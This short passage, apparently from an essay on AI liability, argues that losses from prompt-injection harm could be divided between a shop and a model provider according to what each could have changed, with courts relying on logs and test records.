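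The shop would have less reason to restrict the tool if the provider had to pay for all such harm, and the provider would have less reason to train the model to resist injections if the shop had to pay for all of it. A liability rule could avoid both problems by dividing the loss according to what each company could have changed, but a court would need the logs, test results and permission records to work out the shares.
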